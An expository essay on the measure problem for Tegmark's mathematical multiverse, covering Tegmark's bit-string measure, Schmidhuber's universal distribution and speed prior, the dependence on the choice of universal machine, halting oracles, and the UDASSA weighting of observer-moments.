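# The measure problem for Tegmark's Level IV mathematical multiverse

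## Tegmark's Level IV multiverse and why it needs weights

The Level IV multiverse is the collection of all mathematical structures, each considered a universe as real as our own. Max Tegmark, a cosmologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed it in the late 1990s, partly to explain why our universe obeys the equations it does. Predicting an observation from it requires a rule for how much each structure counts, and the structures do not come with one. Tegmark acknowledges this difficulty, which physicists call the measure problem. A measure is a rule that gives each universe, or each experience, a weight, with a finite total so that the weights can serve as probabilities.

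### The four levels

In *Parallel Universes*, Tegmark (2003) sorted the parallel universes that physicists had discussed into four levels. Level I is the rest of ordinary space. If space is infinite and matter fills it fairly evenly, every possible arrangement of matter occurs somewhere, and Tegmark estimates that your nearest exact copy lives about 10 to the power 10²⁹ metres away. These distant regions have the same laws of physics as ours and differ only in their starting conditions.

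Level II comes from inflation, a burst of very fast expansion in the early universe. In many models, inflation never stops everywhere at once, but only in patches, each of which becomes a bubble containing a whole Level I multiverse. Bubbles can differ in their physical constants, particles and even number of dimensions. Level III consists of the branches of the quantum wavefunction, in interpretations of quantum mechanics where the wavefunction never collapses. Level III has been the most controversial, which Tegmark finds ironic because it adds no new kind of universe to Levels I and II.

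Levels I to III share one mathematical structure with one set of fundamental equations. At Level IV, universes have different fundamental equations, and no path through space or time connects one universe to another.

### Why every structure should exist

*The Mathematical Universe* (Tegmark 2007) gives the fullest argument for Level IV. It starts from a premise that most physicists would grant, that there is an external reality independent of human beings. A complete description of that reality would have to make sense to aliens or supercomputers that share none of our concepts, so it cannot rely on words like "particle" or "observation", which Tegmark calls baggage. Without baggage, the description contains only a set of bare entities with relations between them, which is his definition of a mathematical structure.

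For example, suppose two elements, 0 and 1, follow the rules 0+0=0, 0+1=1, 1+0=1 and 1+1=0. Even and odd numbers follow the same rules, with even as 0 and odd as 1, since two odd numbers add up to an even one. Only the labels differ, so Tegmark counts the two as one structure. By the same reasoning, he argues that if the universe matches some structure perfectly, entity for entity and relation for relation, then it *is* that structure.

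That last step is the most open to dispute. A critic can hold that the universe consists of some stuff that has a mathematical structure. Tegmark answers that the stuff would have no observable effects. This makes it useless to a physicist, but doesn't show that it doesn't exist.

The physicist John Archibald Wheeler asked why, if physicists found the final equations, it would be these equations and not others that describe our universe. Tegmark finds it hard to believe that some mathematical structures exist physically and others don't for no reason, so he proposes that they all do. His Mathematical Universe Hypothesis combines the claim that physical reality is a mathematical structure with the claim that all such structures exist equally. On this view, our equations are something like an address. They identify which structure we are in, and we could only have found ourselves in one where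 observers can live.

The hypothesis excludes imaginable things that have no consistent mathematical definition. Still, critics have objected that some of the universes it allows will feature miracles, such as water turning into wine. Tegmark doubts that miracles could be common in a world regular enough for observers to evolve, but judging what is common already requires weights.

### Prediction as a share of observers

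In a multiverse many observers can have exactly your past and your memories, and none of them can tell which one they are. You could know everything about the whole multiverse and still not know what you will see next. What you could work out is a share: of all the observers with your past, how many go on to see a given outcome? A probability of 50 per cent, as Tegmark (2007), in *The Multiverse Hierarchy*, spells out, means that half of them see it. (Whether to count observers or their momentary experiences is a further choice.)

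Cosmologists already reason this way at Level I. They say that observations of the cosmic microwave background, the afterglow of the Big Bang, rule out the "open universe" model at 99.9 per cent confidence. The model contains infinitely many regions the size of our observable universe, and the hot and cold spots in the afterglow vary in size between regions. The confidence level means that, if the model were true, fewer than one region in a thousand would show spots as large as ours. This fraction is meaningful because the model includes a definite statistical distribution over regions. Tegmark concludes more generally that a multiverse theory is testable only if it specifies both the ensemble and a measure over it.

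Without a measure, fractions of an infinite collection are undefined. The physicist Alan Guth, one of the founders of inflation theory, gave Quanta Magazine (2014) the example of two-headed cows. They are rarer than one-headed cows in a single universe, but an endlessly branching multiverse contains infinitely many of both, so the ratio is infinity over infinity.

The natural first idea is to weigh all structures equally. For a countable infinity, one whose members you can list as first, second, third and so on, this is impossible, and the proof takes two lines:

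- Give every structure the same weight *w*. If *w* is greater than zero, the first *k* structures weigh *kw*, which grows past every bound, so the total is infinite.
- If *w* is zero, the total is zero.

Neither total can be rescaled to 1. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber raised this objection against Tegmark, who had originally spoken of giving all structures equal statistical weight.

There are two ways to avoid this problem, but neither helps much. The first is to drop the rule that the weight of an infinite collection is the sum of its members' weights. Every structure can then have weight zero while the whole collection has weight one, but the individual weights no longer determine the shares of infinite subcollections, which are what we wanted. The second is to move to an uncountable collection. A line segment of length one has a uniform measure even though each of its points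 has length zero. But that measure relies on the notion of length, and nobody has supplied a comparable notion of size for the collection of all structures.

Counting in a fixed order doesn't solve the problem either, because the result depends on the order. If we count through the positive whole numbers in the usual order, the share of even numbers approaches a half. If we instead list two odd numbers, then one even, and repeat (1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6, and so on), every number still appears exactly once, but the share of even numbers approaches a third. Tegmark's own example is the order a word processor would use, 1, 10, 100, 1000, and so on, in which the share approaches 100 per cent, although that list never reaches 2. We can at least say that order of size is the natural one for numbers, but disconnected universes have no natural order.

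### Programs, their lengths and prefix-free codes

Tegmark's candidate for a measure uses ideas from the theory of computation. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape to read from and write on. A universal Turing machine can run any program, because it can imitate any other Turing machine from a description of it. There are infinitely many universal machines, each with its own programming language.

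The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it on a chosen universal machine. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. The shortest program that prints a record of a million coin tosses is almost certainly about as long as the record.

The weighting also needs descriptions that show where they end. A code is prefix-free if no codeword is the beginning of another. The set 0, 10, 110, 111 is prefix-free, but adding 11 would change that, because 110 and 111 both begin with 11. Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* describes a machine whose programs are prefix-free. The machine reads its input one bit at a time, as it needs it, and the program is whatever it has read when it stops reading. No such "self-delimiting" program can be the beginning of another, because the machine would stop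 before reading the rest of the longer one.

### Tegmark's measure

In his 2007 paper, Tegmark adds a second assumption, the Computable Universe Hypothesis, which restricts physical reality to structures whose relations can all be computed by programs that halt. The hypothesis doesn't require anything to run the universe forward step by step. Tegmark proposes it mainly because Gödel's incompleteness theorems and the related halting problem make him worry that a relation may not be properly defined if no halting program can evaluate it.

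The restriction also makes the collection countable, because each computable structure has a finite description and there are only countably many finite bit strings. Each structure has a finite complexity on which a weight could depend.

Tegmark then suggests what he calls the most obvious measure. An infinite bit string with a binary point in front of it is a number between 0 and 1. The numbers that begin with a given *n*-bit string fill an interval of length 2⁻ⁿ, which is also the probability that *n* tosses of a fair coin produce that string. Those that begin with the bits 10, for instance, fill the quarter from 1/2 to 3/4. The weight of a structure is the fraction of the interval from 0 to 1 covered by numbers that begin with a description of it. A structure whose only description is 10 bits long has weight 1/1024, and each extra bit would halve that.

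This works only if the descriptions are prefix-free. If every bit string described some structure, the 2ⁿ strings of length *n*, each with weight 2⁻ⁿ, would have a total weight of 1. Since there are infinitely many lengths, the total over all strings would again be infinite. The stretches would overlap, because every string that begins with 10 also begins with 1, so the same parts of the interval would be counted repeatedly. In a prefix-free code the stretches don't overlap, so their total can't exceed the length of the interval, which is 1. For the code 0, 10, 110, 111, the total is ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + ⅛ = 1.

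Anyone who knows Tegmark's scheme for writing down finite structures can work out from a description's opening digits where it ends. The two-element structure above becomes 11220000110. The first two digits give the number of sets and the number of relations, one of each. The third gives the number of elements in the set, and the fourth gives the number of arguments the relation takes. The next three zeros mean that both arguments and the result come from that one set, and the last four digits, 0110, are the addition table.

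An earlier version of the proposal, in the 2003 paper, set *n* to the length of the shortest description. Tegmark noted that this rule amounts to giving equal weight to all infinite bit strings, rather than to all structures. He predicted from it that we should probably find ourselves in one of the simplest structures complex enough to contain observers.

### The costs Tegmark admits

The weights depend on how one encodes structures as bit strings, and Tegmark concedes that no obvious candidate exists for the right encoding. Given any prefix-free code, one can give any chosen structure the codeword 0 and put a 1 in front of every other codeword. The new code is still prefix-free, and the chosen structure now has at least half of the total weight. Ruling out contrived codes would require a definition of "contrived", and Schmidhuber's weighting of programs faces the same question about the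 choice of machine. This is especially awkward for Level IV because an encoding looks very much like a free parameter, and Tegmark counts it a great merit of the theory that it has no free parameters and takes zero bits to specify.

A structure also has many descriptions. Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false, can be described with eight relations or with the single relation "nand" (not both), from which the others follow. A simple program can check whether two descriptions of finite structures are equivalent. No program can do this for all computable structures, because no program can decide in every case whether two computations define the same function. So if equivalent descriptions should count only once, no general method can find all the duplicates. Tegmark thinks that if this has any observable effect, it will be through the measure.

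The most immediate trouble is with physics. Virtually every successful theory in its history uses the continuum, in the form of real or complex numbers, and a typical real number takes infinitely many bits to write down. It cannot even be the input to a halting program. Tegmark considers two ways out:

- Physicists could replace the real numbers with a countable stand-in such as the algebraic numbers, the solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients. These allow exact computation, but algebraic functions are not closed under integration, which wrecks the usual methods for solving the differential equations of classical physics.
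- They could treat the continuum as an approximation to something discrete, as the equations of fluid flow approximate a crowd of atoms. Tegmark points out that nobody has measured anything to more than about 15 significant digits, and that no experiment has depended on a true continuum.

The second route seems more promising, but in 2007 it was not yet a theory. The Computable Universe Hypothesis also appears to bring back a division between real and unreal structures, and the case for Level IV rested on rejecting any such division. Tegmark guesses that the uncomputable structures were never properly defined, in which case nothing real has been left out. Most mathematicians work with the real numbers every day and would want a stronger argument.

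### Objections from Vilenkin and Woit

The cosmologist Alexander Vilenkin raised a different problem in his 2006 book *Many Worlds in One*. The number of mathematical structures grows with complexity, so a typical structure should be enormous and cumbersome, yet the laws of our world look simple and elegant. He anticipated the reply that complex structures might carry less weight, and asked who would set the weights. A weighting is itself mathematical, so it ought already to be in the collection, along with every rival weighting.

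Vilenkin's objection that a typical structure would be cumbersome is weaker than it looks, at least for computable structures. It relies on counting structures equally, which is impossible in a countably infinite collection. If the weights in any measure with a total of 1 are added one structure at a time, the sum passes 0.99 after finitely many structures. If the most complex of these has a complexity of *N* bits, all structures more complex than that share less than one per cent of the weight. Every measure on the collection therefore penalises complexity in the long run. But this doesn't settle Vilenkin's question about who sets the weights, because *N* need not be small. A measure concentrated on structures of around a billion bits is mathematically as legitimate as 2⁻ⁿ.

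In *Our Mathematical Universe* (2014), a review of Tegmark's popular book, the Columbia University mathematical physicist Peter Woit called a measure on the space of all mathematical structures "nonsensical". In the discussion under the review, he said Tegmark's problem is worse than a measure problem, because Tegmark cannot characterise the space he wants to put a measure on. This seems right for the full Level IV multiverse, where it is hard to specify what "all structures" includes. The computable version avoids the worst of this problem because its members are the structures that halting programs can define. That collection is definite, even though no program can list exactly the definitions that always halt.

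Tegmark's general answer to worries about measure, given in 2007, was that the problem is also unsolved at Level II, so it can hardly count as a proven show-stopper for Level IV specifically. The problem has remained unsolved at Level II. In *Eternal inflation*, the philosopher of science John Norton (2018) reported that no unique probability measure can be recovered over the bubble universes, although he denied that all inductive reasoning about them must therefore fail. Guth (2022) was still lecturing on the difficulty in *The Measure Problem in Eternally Inflating Universes*.

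Level II also has a measure problem, but this is only a limited defence of Level IV, because it doesn't remove the problem, which is worse at Level IV. Level II bubbles belong to one spacetime under one set of laws, so cosmologists at least have physical quantities from which to build a measure. Vilenkin and others, for example, have tried weighting universes by their volume, though Tegmark objects that doubling an infinite volume leaves it infinite. Level IV universes have no common volume or clock, and in 2003 Tegmark himself called the problem "severe" at Level II and "horrendous" at Level IV.

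In *The universal theory of structure*, the philosopher Colin Hamlin (2025) defends the Mathematical Universe Hypothesis but concedes more than Tegmark did. He answers Vilenkin by saying that claims about the typical observer are undefined until someone supplies a measure. He gives the same answer to the physicist David Deutsch, who argued that most universes with observers would be chaotic outside the observer's own brain, so we should expect to die at once. This answer removes both objections, but it also ends Tegmark's hope of testing the theory by asking whether our universe is typical, and Hamlin accepts that the theory currently makes no predictions.

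He is also unconvinced by the available repairs. He calls the restriction to computable or finite structures ad hoc, and says that weighting by complexity has no principled advantage over other weightings. He even doubts that a measure on all structures is possible. Given any formal theory of structures, one can add axioms that describe structures it missed, so no formal theory covers the whole collection, and it is unclear how anyone could define a measure on it. This doubt concerns the unrestricted Level IV multiverse. Halting programs form a fixed, countable set, so measures on them certainly exist, but there are far too many to choose from.

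## Weighting universes by program length and running time

Schmidhuber chooses a measure by starting from programs instead of mathematical structures. A universal machine that reads random bits is more likely to run a given short program than a given long one, and these probabilities can serve as weights. He later added a penalty for programs that take a long time to run.

### One program that runs them all

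Schmidhuber (1997), in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, imagined a "Great Programmer" who writes a single program that runs all possible (meaning computable) universes on one big computer. Each universe evolves in discrete time steps, and a finite number of bits describes its state at each step. Its history is then a string of bits, and any program that prints the string computes the universe.

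Many programs never stop, so the master program alternates between them, a method called dovetailing. It gives the first program every second step, the second program every second one of the remaining steps, and so on, so program number *k* gets a share of 2⁻ᵏ of the computer's time. However small these shares are, the master program eventually computes every moment of every computable universe. The inhabitants don't notice the pauses, since their clocks advance only when their own program runs.

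Running every universe takes less information than running one picked at random. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ programs shorter than *n* − *c* bits, so fewer than one in 2ᶜ of the *n*-bit histories has a program that short. Most histories therefore need a program about as long as themselves, while the master program that runs them all is very short. Level IV appeals to Tegmark for the same reason, since he says it takes zero bits to specify. In both cases, the short description covers only the whole collection, and we still need weights to work out what we should expect to see.

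Tegmark's computable structures need only have relations that halting programs can evaluate, and they need no time order. Schmidhuber's universes are processes with a first moment, and their programs may run forever. Many of these programs can print the same history, but this isn't a problem because their weights add up, whereas Tegmark has to worry about duplicate descriptions.

In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), Schmidhuber suggested that Tegmark's collection of universes and his own each in a sense include the other. A program can list all the provable theorems of every set of axioms, and number theory can encode every computation. But a list of theorems doesn't fully capture the structure they describe. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no program can list all the truths of arithmetic without also listing falsehoods, so this argument doesn't show that Schmidhuber's collection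 includes all of Level IV.

### The universal distribution

Suppose that a fair coin supplies the machine's input bits. The chance that it reads a particular program of length *l* is 2⁻ˡ. The universal distribution gives a history *x* the combined chance of all the programs that produce it:

M(x) = Σ 2⁻ˡ⁽ᵖ⁾, summed over all programs *p* whose output begins with *x*.

The programs are self-delimiting, so their total weight can't exceed 1. The probability that a given continuation follows the string *x* is the weight of *x* followed by that continuation, divided by the weight of *x*. The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff developed this approach in the 1960s as a theory of prediction, and Schmidhuber applied it to the histories of whole universes.

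This sum includes every program, unlike Tegmark's earlier 2⁻ⁿ measure, which used only the shortest description. But for programs that halt, the coding theorem shows that the sum is at most a constant factor larger than the shortest program's contribution, and that factor doesn't depend on *x*.

Weighting universes by program length makes simple laws dominate. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, Matolcsi gives the example of a law under which the sun rises every day until 1 June 2026 and never again. Until that day it fits the evidence as well as the ordinary law does, but its program needs extra bits to state the exception. If the exception takes 50 bits, the ordinary law has 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) times the weight. A great many exceptions are possible, but they concern different dates and places, so few affect any one prediction.

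Leaving some events to chance doesn't reduce the total weight of a set of laws either. A program can implement the laws and read one more input bit whenever it needs a random outcome. After *n* such events there are 2ⁿ possible histories, each with 2⁻ⁿ of the laws' weight, so the total is unchanged.

Nobody can compute M(x) exactly. One can run all programs for longer and longer, adding 2⁻ˡ whenever one of them outputs *x*, and the total will approach M(x) from below. But at any stage some programs will still be running, and no general method can tell whether any of them will output *x* later, which is a form of the halting problem. So this procedure never gives a guaranteed margin of error.

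The cryptographer Hal Finney (2005), in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, first saw this as a practical nuisance and then as something worse. If these weights govern what we experience, we experience the effects of an uncomputable formula, which is odd in a theory where everything is computable. Matolcsi is less troubled, and thinks an uncomputable definition could still give probabilities a philosophical grounding. I would side with Matolcsi's reply only as far as existence is concerned:

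 a quantity can have a definite value that nobody is able to calculate, but it is of little use to anyone who wants a forecast.

### The speed prior

In 1997 Schmidhuber assumed that computing time did not matter to the Great Programmer, his hypothetical being who runs the universes. By 2000 he assumed instead that whatever computes the universes has limited resources, and he postulated that all the histories that take more than *t* steps to compute should together have a weight inversely proportional to *t*. *The Speed Prior* (Schmidhuber 2002) presented the resulting weighting as a basis for near-optimal computable predictions.

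The definition relies on a faster master program called FAST, which works in phases numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on:

- In phase *i*, FAST runs every program of length *l* up to *i* for 2ⁱ⁻ˡ steps.
- Phase *i* has weight 2⁻ⁱ. Each phase takes about twice as long as the one before, so it gets half the weight.
- Within a phase, each program that outputs *x* in its allotted time contributes 2⁻ˡ.

A 40-bit program that needs 2³⁰ steps (about a billion) to output a history contributes the same weight as a 50-bit program that outputs another history in 2¹⁰ steps (1,024). The 40-bit program first succeeds in phase 70, where it has 2⁷⁰⁻⁴⁰ steps, and contributes 2⁻⁷⁰ × 2⁻⁴⁰ = 2⁻¹¹⁰. The 50-bit program first succeeds in phase 60 and contributes 2⁻⁶⁰ × 2⁻⁵⁰, which is also 2⁻¹¹⁰. Later phases double both totals.

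*Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) proved that the speed prior equals the sum of 2⁻²ˡ/*t* up to a constant factor, where *l* is a program's length and *t* its running time. Length counts twice because a longer program has a smaller weight within each phase and starts in a later phase. The paper also proposed a variant, 2⁻ˡ/*t*, in which length counts once.

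| Weighting | 40 bits, 2³⁰ steps | 50 bits, 2¹⁰ steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal distribution, 2⁻ˡ | 2⁻⁴⁰ | 2⁻⁵⁰ | 40-bit program favoured 1,024 to 1 |
| Speed prior, 2⁻²ˡ/*t* | 2⁻¹¹⁰ | 2⁻¹¹⁰ | Tie |
| Variant of Filan and colleagues, 2⁻ˡ/*t* | 2⁻⁷⁰ | 2⁻⁶⁰ | 50-bit program favoured 1,024 to 1 |

Under the variant, the total weight of everything that takes more than *t* steps is also at most 1/*t*, and only the fastest programs matter in the long run. Schmidhuber had used these two properties to justify his formula, so they aren't a reason to prefer either one. Both weightings are computable but impractical. The best methods Filan and colleagues found take exponential time for the speed prior and doubly exponential time for the variant.

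The penalty on running time is hard to justify for Level IV, because nothing has to run Tegmark's structures and so they have no running time to penalise. Schmidhuber's argument assumes a computer outside our universe whose owner wants to save computing time, and the only evidence he offers for one is that the idea is plausible.

### Schmidhuber's predictions in 2026

The speed prior makes predictions that conventional physics doesn't. Schmidhuber listed them in *The New AI* (2003) and repeated three in a later lecture, Serious Science's *Speed Prior*.

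One prediction concerns the universe's future age. If later moments take about as much computation as earlier ones, the probability that the universe will last 2ⁿ times longer than it has so far is at most about 2⁻ⁿ. It is now nearly 14 billion years old, so its chance of reaching 14 trillion years would be at most about one in a thousand. Schmidhuber conceded that nobody can verify this. The universe's survival since 2003 is no evidence either way, because it was almost certain to last another 23 years even if his formula is right.

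He also predicted that apparent randomness in physics is the output of a fast pseudo-random generator, a short program whose results only look random, as the digits of π do. The timing of neutron decays, for example, should follow a hidden pattern that may connect widely separated neutrons. This prediction follows from the double counting of length. If a universe's program has to read *n* random bits, each of the 2ⁿ possible histories loses a factor of 2²ⁿ in weight, so together they still lose a factor of 2ⁿ. A generator has a fixed length however many random-looking events it supplies, so a universe that uses one has far more weight once there are many such events.

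This argument fails in Filan and colleagues' variant, because each history's weight falls by only a factor of 2ⁿ and there are 2ⁿ histories, so only the running time reduces their total weight. The prediction therefore depends on a detail of the formula that Schmidhuber's postulate doesn't specify. No physicist has found such a generator. Schmidhuber attributed the lack of evidence to how few people had looked, and he admitted that a failed search wouldn't refute him, because there is no known limit on how long the search might take.

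Schmidhuber's prediction that large-scale quantum computation would not work well is easier to test. As far as anyone knows, the number of steps an ordinary computer needs to simulate a quantum computer grows exponentially with the number of quantum bits, or qubits, so a universe in which large quantum computers worked would take a very large number of steps to compute. In the lecture, he allowed that machines for simulating quantum systems may do well, and limited the prediction to universal quantum computers of the kind that could break cryptographic codes.

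Results from 2026 tend to count against Schmidhuber. In July, IBM (2026) announced that it and the University of Chicago had performed computations beyond the reach of leading classical simulation methods, with grounds for trusting the results. *A new record in quantum error correction* (Hughes, 2026) reported that Quantinuum's Helios processor had reached a failure rate of 0.0005 per cent, which suggests that reliable machines may need far fewer qubits than people had thought. Errors are still a serious obstacle, as *Google's Quantum Computer Just Achieved a Major Breakthrough With 'Magic States'* (Starr, 2026) stressed in October, and the large code-breaking machines that Schmidhuber had in mind have not yet been built.

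Even a calculation that no supercomputer can do is a weak test of the speed prior, because the prior penalises the running time of the whole universe. Such a calculation may add little to the running time of everything since the Big Bang. A few hundred reliable qubits would be a better test. Fully describing the state of 400 qubits takes 2⁴⁰⁰ numbers, or about 10¹²⁰, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

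### The choice of machine

All these weights depend on which universal machine reads the programs. In 1997 Schmidhuber said that the choice was not important, because of what he called the compiler theorem. For any two universal machines A and B, there is a compiler, a fixed string of bits that can be put in front of any program for A to make B produce the output that A would. If the compiler is *c* bits long, B gives every history at least 2⁻ᶜ times the weight that A gives it. Another compiler does the same in the opposite direction, so the two machines' weights agree up to a constant factor.

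The constant can be enormous. A 100-bit compiler, about as much information as a dozen typed letters, allows a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or roughly 10³⁰. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives a more extreme case, using the same trick as the contrived code that gave a chosen structure the codeword 0. An ordinary machine will almost certainly give a record of a million coin tosses a weight of around 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Suppose a second machine prints this record if its first input bit is 0, and otherwise passes the remaining bits to the ordinary machine. The second machine is still universal, but it gives the record more than half of the total weight.

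The speed prior has an additional problem because machines also differ in speed. A machine with one tape can need up to the square of the number of steps that a machine with several tapes needs, so 2³⁰ steps could become 2⁶⁰. This gap grows with the running time, so no constant factor can bound it. Schmidhuber specified several work tapes partly to avoid this.

Finney illustrated the objection with a coin toss. One universal machine might make heads more likely and another tails, and the two predictions of what we will see can't both be right. He concluded that one particular machine must generate the multiverse, but he knew of nothing in the theory of computation that determines which one. He hoped that some machine would eventually prove to be the obvious "unit" machine, but admitted that this was relatively unlikely.

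The usual reply is that enough evidence outweighs the constant. Suppose a machine gives a wrong law 2¹⁰⁰ times the weight of the right one, and the wrong law gives each observation half the probability that the right one does. After 100 observations the two laws have equal weight, and after 200 the right law has 2¹⁰⁰ times the weight of the wrong one. Solomonoff proved more generally that if the true probabilities are computable, the predictions converge to them and the total expected error stays finite. So for a coin that people toss often enough, any two machines will eventually give nearly the same predictions.

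But evidence can only separate hypotheses whose predictions differ about something already observed. Matolcsi imagines a convoluted machine whose programming language has "Bigfoot is standing next door at this moment" built into it. Your past experience of rooms without Bigfoot fits the laws of physics plus Bigfoot next door now just as well as it fits the laws of physics alone. The machines' predictions will agree eventually, but that doesn't help you if you have to decide now whether to open the door.

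The reply also concerns a learner inside one universe, whereas a measure on the multiverse is supposed to give the weight of one kind of universe relative to another. No observation changes that ratio, and it has no definite value until someone specifies the machine.

Müller tried to find a natural machine by comparing how easily machines can imitate one another. His contrived machine can imitate the ordinary one after a single extra bit, while the ordinary one needs about a million bits to imitate the contrived one. Unnatural machines may be harder to imitate in general, so Müller considered a random walk over universal machines, in which each random bit turns the current machine into one that it can imitate. If the walk spent a fixed share of its time at each machine in the long run, those shares would be natural weights for the machines.

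A random walk from machine to machine, where each step goes to a machine that the current one imitates, does not settle into fixed shares of time on each machine. Müller constructed an endless chain of machines, each of which imitates the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1. A walk that enters the chain has a positive chance of never leaving it, which rules out fixed shares. Some restricted sets of machines do have fixed shares, but then one has to choose the set.

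He also gave a more general reason for the failure. Applying any reversible, computable relabelling of output strings to the output of every machine leaves the collection of machines unchanged, along with the facts about which machines can imitate which. Any weighting based only on those facts must therefore give a string the same weight as its relabelled version. Repeated relabelling can turn a string into infinitely many others, which would all need equal weight, and as in the earlier problem of equal weights, that is possible only if the weight is zero. Müller concluded that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail. One could still choose a machine on other grounds, such as having the smallest table of rules, but one would then have to defend that measure of size.

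### Halting oracles and uncomputable worlds

The other restriction is to computable worlds. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, questioned it in *is induction unformalizable?* (Dai, 2005), a story he posted to an email list in July 2005. In the story, aliens offer to sell Earth black boxes that work as halting oracles. A halting oracle says whether any given program ever stops, which no ordinary computer can do. Earth's best scientists can find nothing wrong with a free sample, but an AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud forbids the sale. Its designers gave it the universal distribution, so it assigns zero probability to halting oracles and attributes the sample's perfect record to chance.

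Dai argued that we wouldn't reason like this. We might at first find the claim very unlikely, but enough evidence would persuade us. That couldn't happen if we started with a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise.

One repair is to base the weights on a more powerful kind of machine. Schmidhuber had already described machines that can revise their earlier output. Such a machine could write a 0 for every program and change it to a 1 if the program stops. Each entry changes at most once, so the list settles on the answers a halting oracle would give. But no machine of this kind can determine in general which programs' outputs will settle, so an oracle for that question has zero weight. Dai noted that the same problem arises with any type of computer, since there is always a more powerful type that can solve its halting problem.

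He had earlier proposed skipping all these levels by using set theory, the language in which mathematicians can define nearly everything they study. In his set-theoretic measure, a description of *l* symbols from an alphabet of *n* symbols adds *n*⁻ˡ to the weight of the object it describes. A description can define an object without giving a way to compute it. For example, "the set of all programs that stop" is a valid definition in set theory, so worlds with halting oracles can have positive weight.

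By the time he told the story, Dai had found that this fails in the same way for a device that can tell whether any statement of set theory is true. The logician Alfred Tarski proved that a language of this kind can't define truth for its own statements, so the device has no finite description in set theory and gets a weight of zero. Dai thought such a device very unlikely but not impossible. Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, added that one would also have to choose among formal set theories, just as one has to choose among machines.

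No measure can give positive weight to every structure if there are uncountably many of them. If the total weight is 1, at most one structure can weigh more than a half, at most two can weigh more than a third, and so on, so only countably many structures can have positive weight. A measure could still give positive weight to a large class of uncomputable worlds taken together, but someone would have to define such a measure.

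Defenders of the universal distribution can reply that the AI in the story has misjudged what its own weights imply. Every finite list of answers has some program that prints it, so none of the answers the scientists observe has zero probability. The distribution also has a property called dominance, which means that for any computable forecasting method, there is a constant *c* such that the distribution gives the observed data at least 2⁻ᶜ times the probability that the method gave them. This holds even if the data come from an uncomputable source. If the scientists' own reasoning is computable, their forecasts, including any they make by trusting the box, can't outscore the universal distribution's by more than that fixed factor, however long the test goes on.

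This is a good defence of the universal distribution as a predictor, although it limits only the total loss and not the loss on each bet. Nobody will see more than finitely many of the box's answers, so a forecaster loses little by giving zero probability to the claim that the box is right about every program. In a theory of what exists, giving it zero probability means that no universe contains a halting oracle. Good forecasts can't support that conclusion, because they would be just as good in a universe that did contain one.

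## Weighting moments of experience: UDASSA

Weights on universes aren't enough to determine what an observer should expect, because one universe can contain many observers. Suppose that for every *n* there is a universe with an *n*-bit program and 4ⁿ observers. That universe has weight 2⁻ⁿ, so if each observer gets that full weight, their combined weight is 2⁻ⁿ × 4ⁿ = 2ⁿ. The total over all *n* is infinite, even though the universes' weights add up to at most 1. Dividing each universe's weight equally among its observers would make the total finite, but this fails for a universe with infinitely many observers, just as equal weights failed for structures.

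UDASSA gives weights to observer-moments instead. An observer-moment is a stretch of one observer's experience so brief that nothing perceptibly changes within it. A good enough scanner could record the state of the brain during that stretch as a string of bits. The moment's weight is the weight that the universal distribution (the "UD" in the name) gives this string. The rest of the name stands for the absolute self-selection assumption, the rule that you should reason as if your present observer-moment had been drawn at random from all observer-moments, with probabilities proportional to these weights. Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* describes this rule as a variant of an assumption by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which concerned whole observers. The weights have a finite total even if some universes are infinite.

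UDASSA is Dai's idea. Dai (1999), in *consciousness based on information or computation?*, asked how much different computers add to the measure of conscious experience, and the wiki page *UDASSA* traces the theory to his posts on the everything-list, an email list about theories on which everything possible exists. Finney (2005), in *UD + ASSA*, gave the first full statement. Paul Christiano reached the same theory independently in *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* (Christiano 2011) and credited Dai after learning of the earlier work. Dai had given up the theory by then. Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 1*, argued that an agent should weigh the outcomes it cares about rather than its own moments of experience, though he still thought the theory a useful stepping stone.

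### A universe and a pointer

Finney suspected that most of the weight of a moment like yours comes from programs with two parts. The first part generates a universe, and the second finds an observer in it and outputs that observer's state.

Suppose, for illustration, that the laws and initial conditions take 1,000 bits and the pointer takes 300. This two-part program contributes 2⁻¹³⁰⁰ to the weight of your moment. A program that spells out your brain state bit by bit would need about 8 billion bits if the state fills a gigabyte, and would contribute about 2 to the power −8,000,000,000. Only the ratio of the two contributions matters, and the two-part program's is vastly larger.

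The observable universe has room for roughly 10⁸⁴ brain-sized volumes, so about 280 bits are enough to number them all. Picking out a tenth of a second since the Big Bang takes another 60 or so, which brings the total to about 340 bits, somewhat above the 300-bit figure. The pointer must also include instructions for turning the physics at that spot into a description of a mental state, and nobody knows how long those are.

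The pointer also deals with universes that contain everything. A list member who posted as hal (1999) discussed a trivial program that just counts. It eventually prints every string, including a description of your brain, so if a universe passed on its full weight to everything in it, you should conclude that you live in a list of numbers. But a pointer into the list has to give the right number, which is about as long as the brain state itself, so the counting program adds next to nothing. The same goes for anyone who claims to find a mind in the atoms of a piece of furniture, because the interpreting program has to contain the mind. (As the 1999 post *Computability of consciousness* noted, one can still cheat by choosing a peculiar machine, on which a couch maps very simply to Einstein's brain.)

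Marcus Hutter turned nearly the same idea into a rule for choosing between physical theories. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, considers all pairs of programs in which one generates a universe and the other extracts an observer's view from it. Among the pairs that reproduce everything the observer has seen so far, the best theory is the one with the smallest combined length. His estimates of the cost of locating yourself are low:

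- 75 bits pick out the Sun from all the stars that have ever existed, about 3 × 10²² of them.
- 3 bits pick out the Earth from the eight planets.
- 33 bits pick out one person from 7 billion.

Hutter also guessed that about 20,000 characters of code could simulate known physics, and that the shortest program might be a tenth as long. That shortest program would be 16,000 bits, far more than the 1,000 in the example above but still a tiny fraction of 8 billion.

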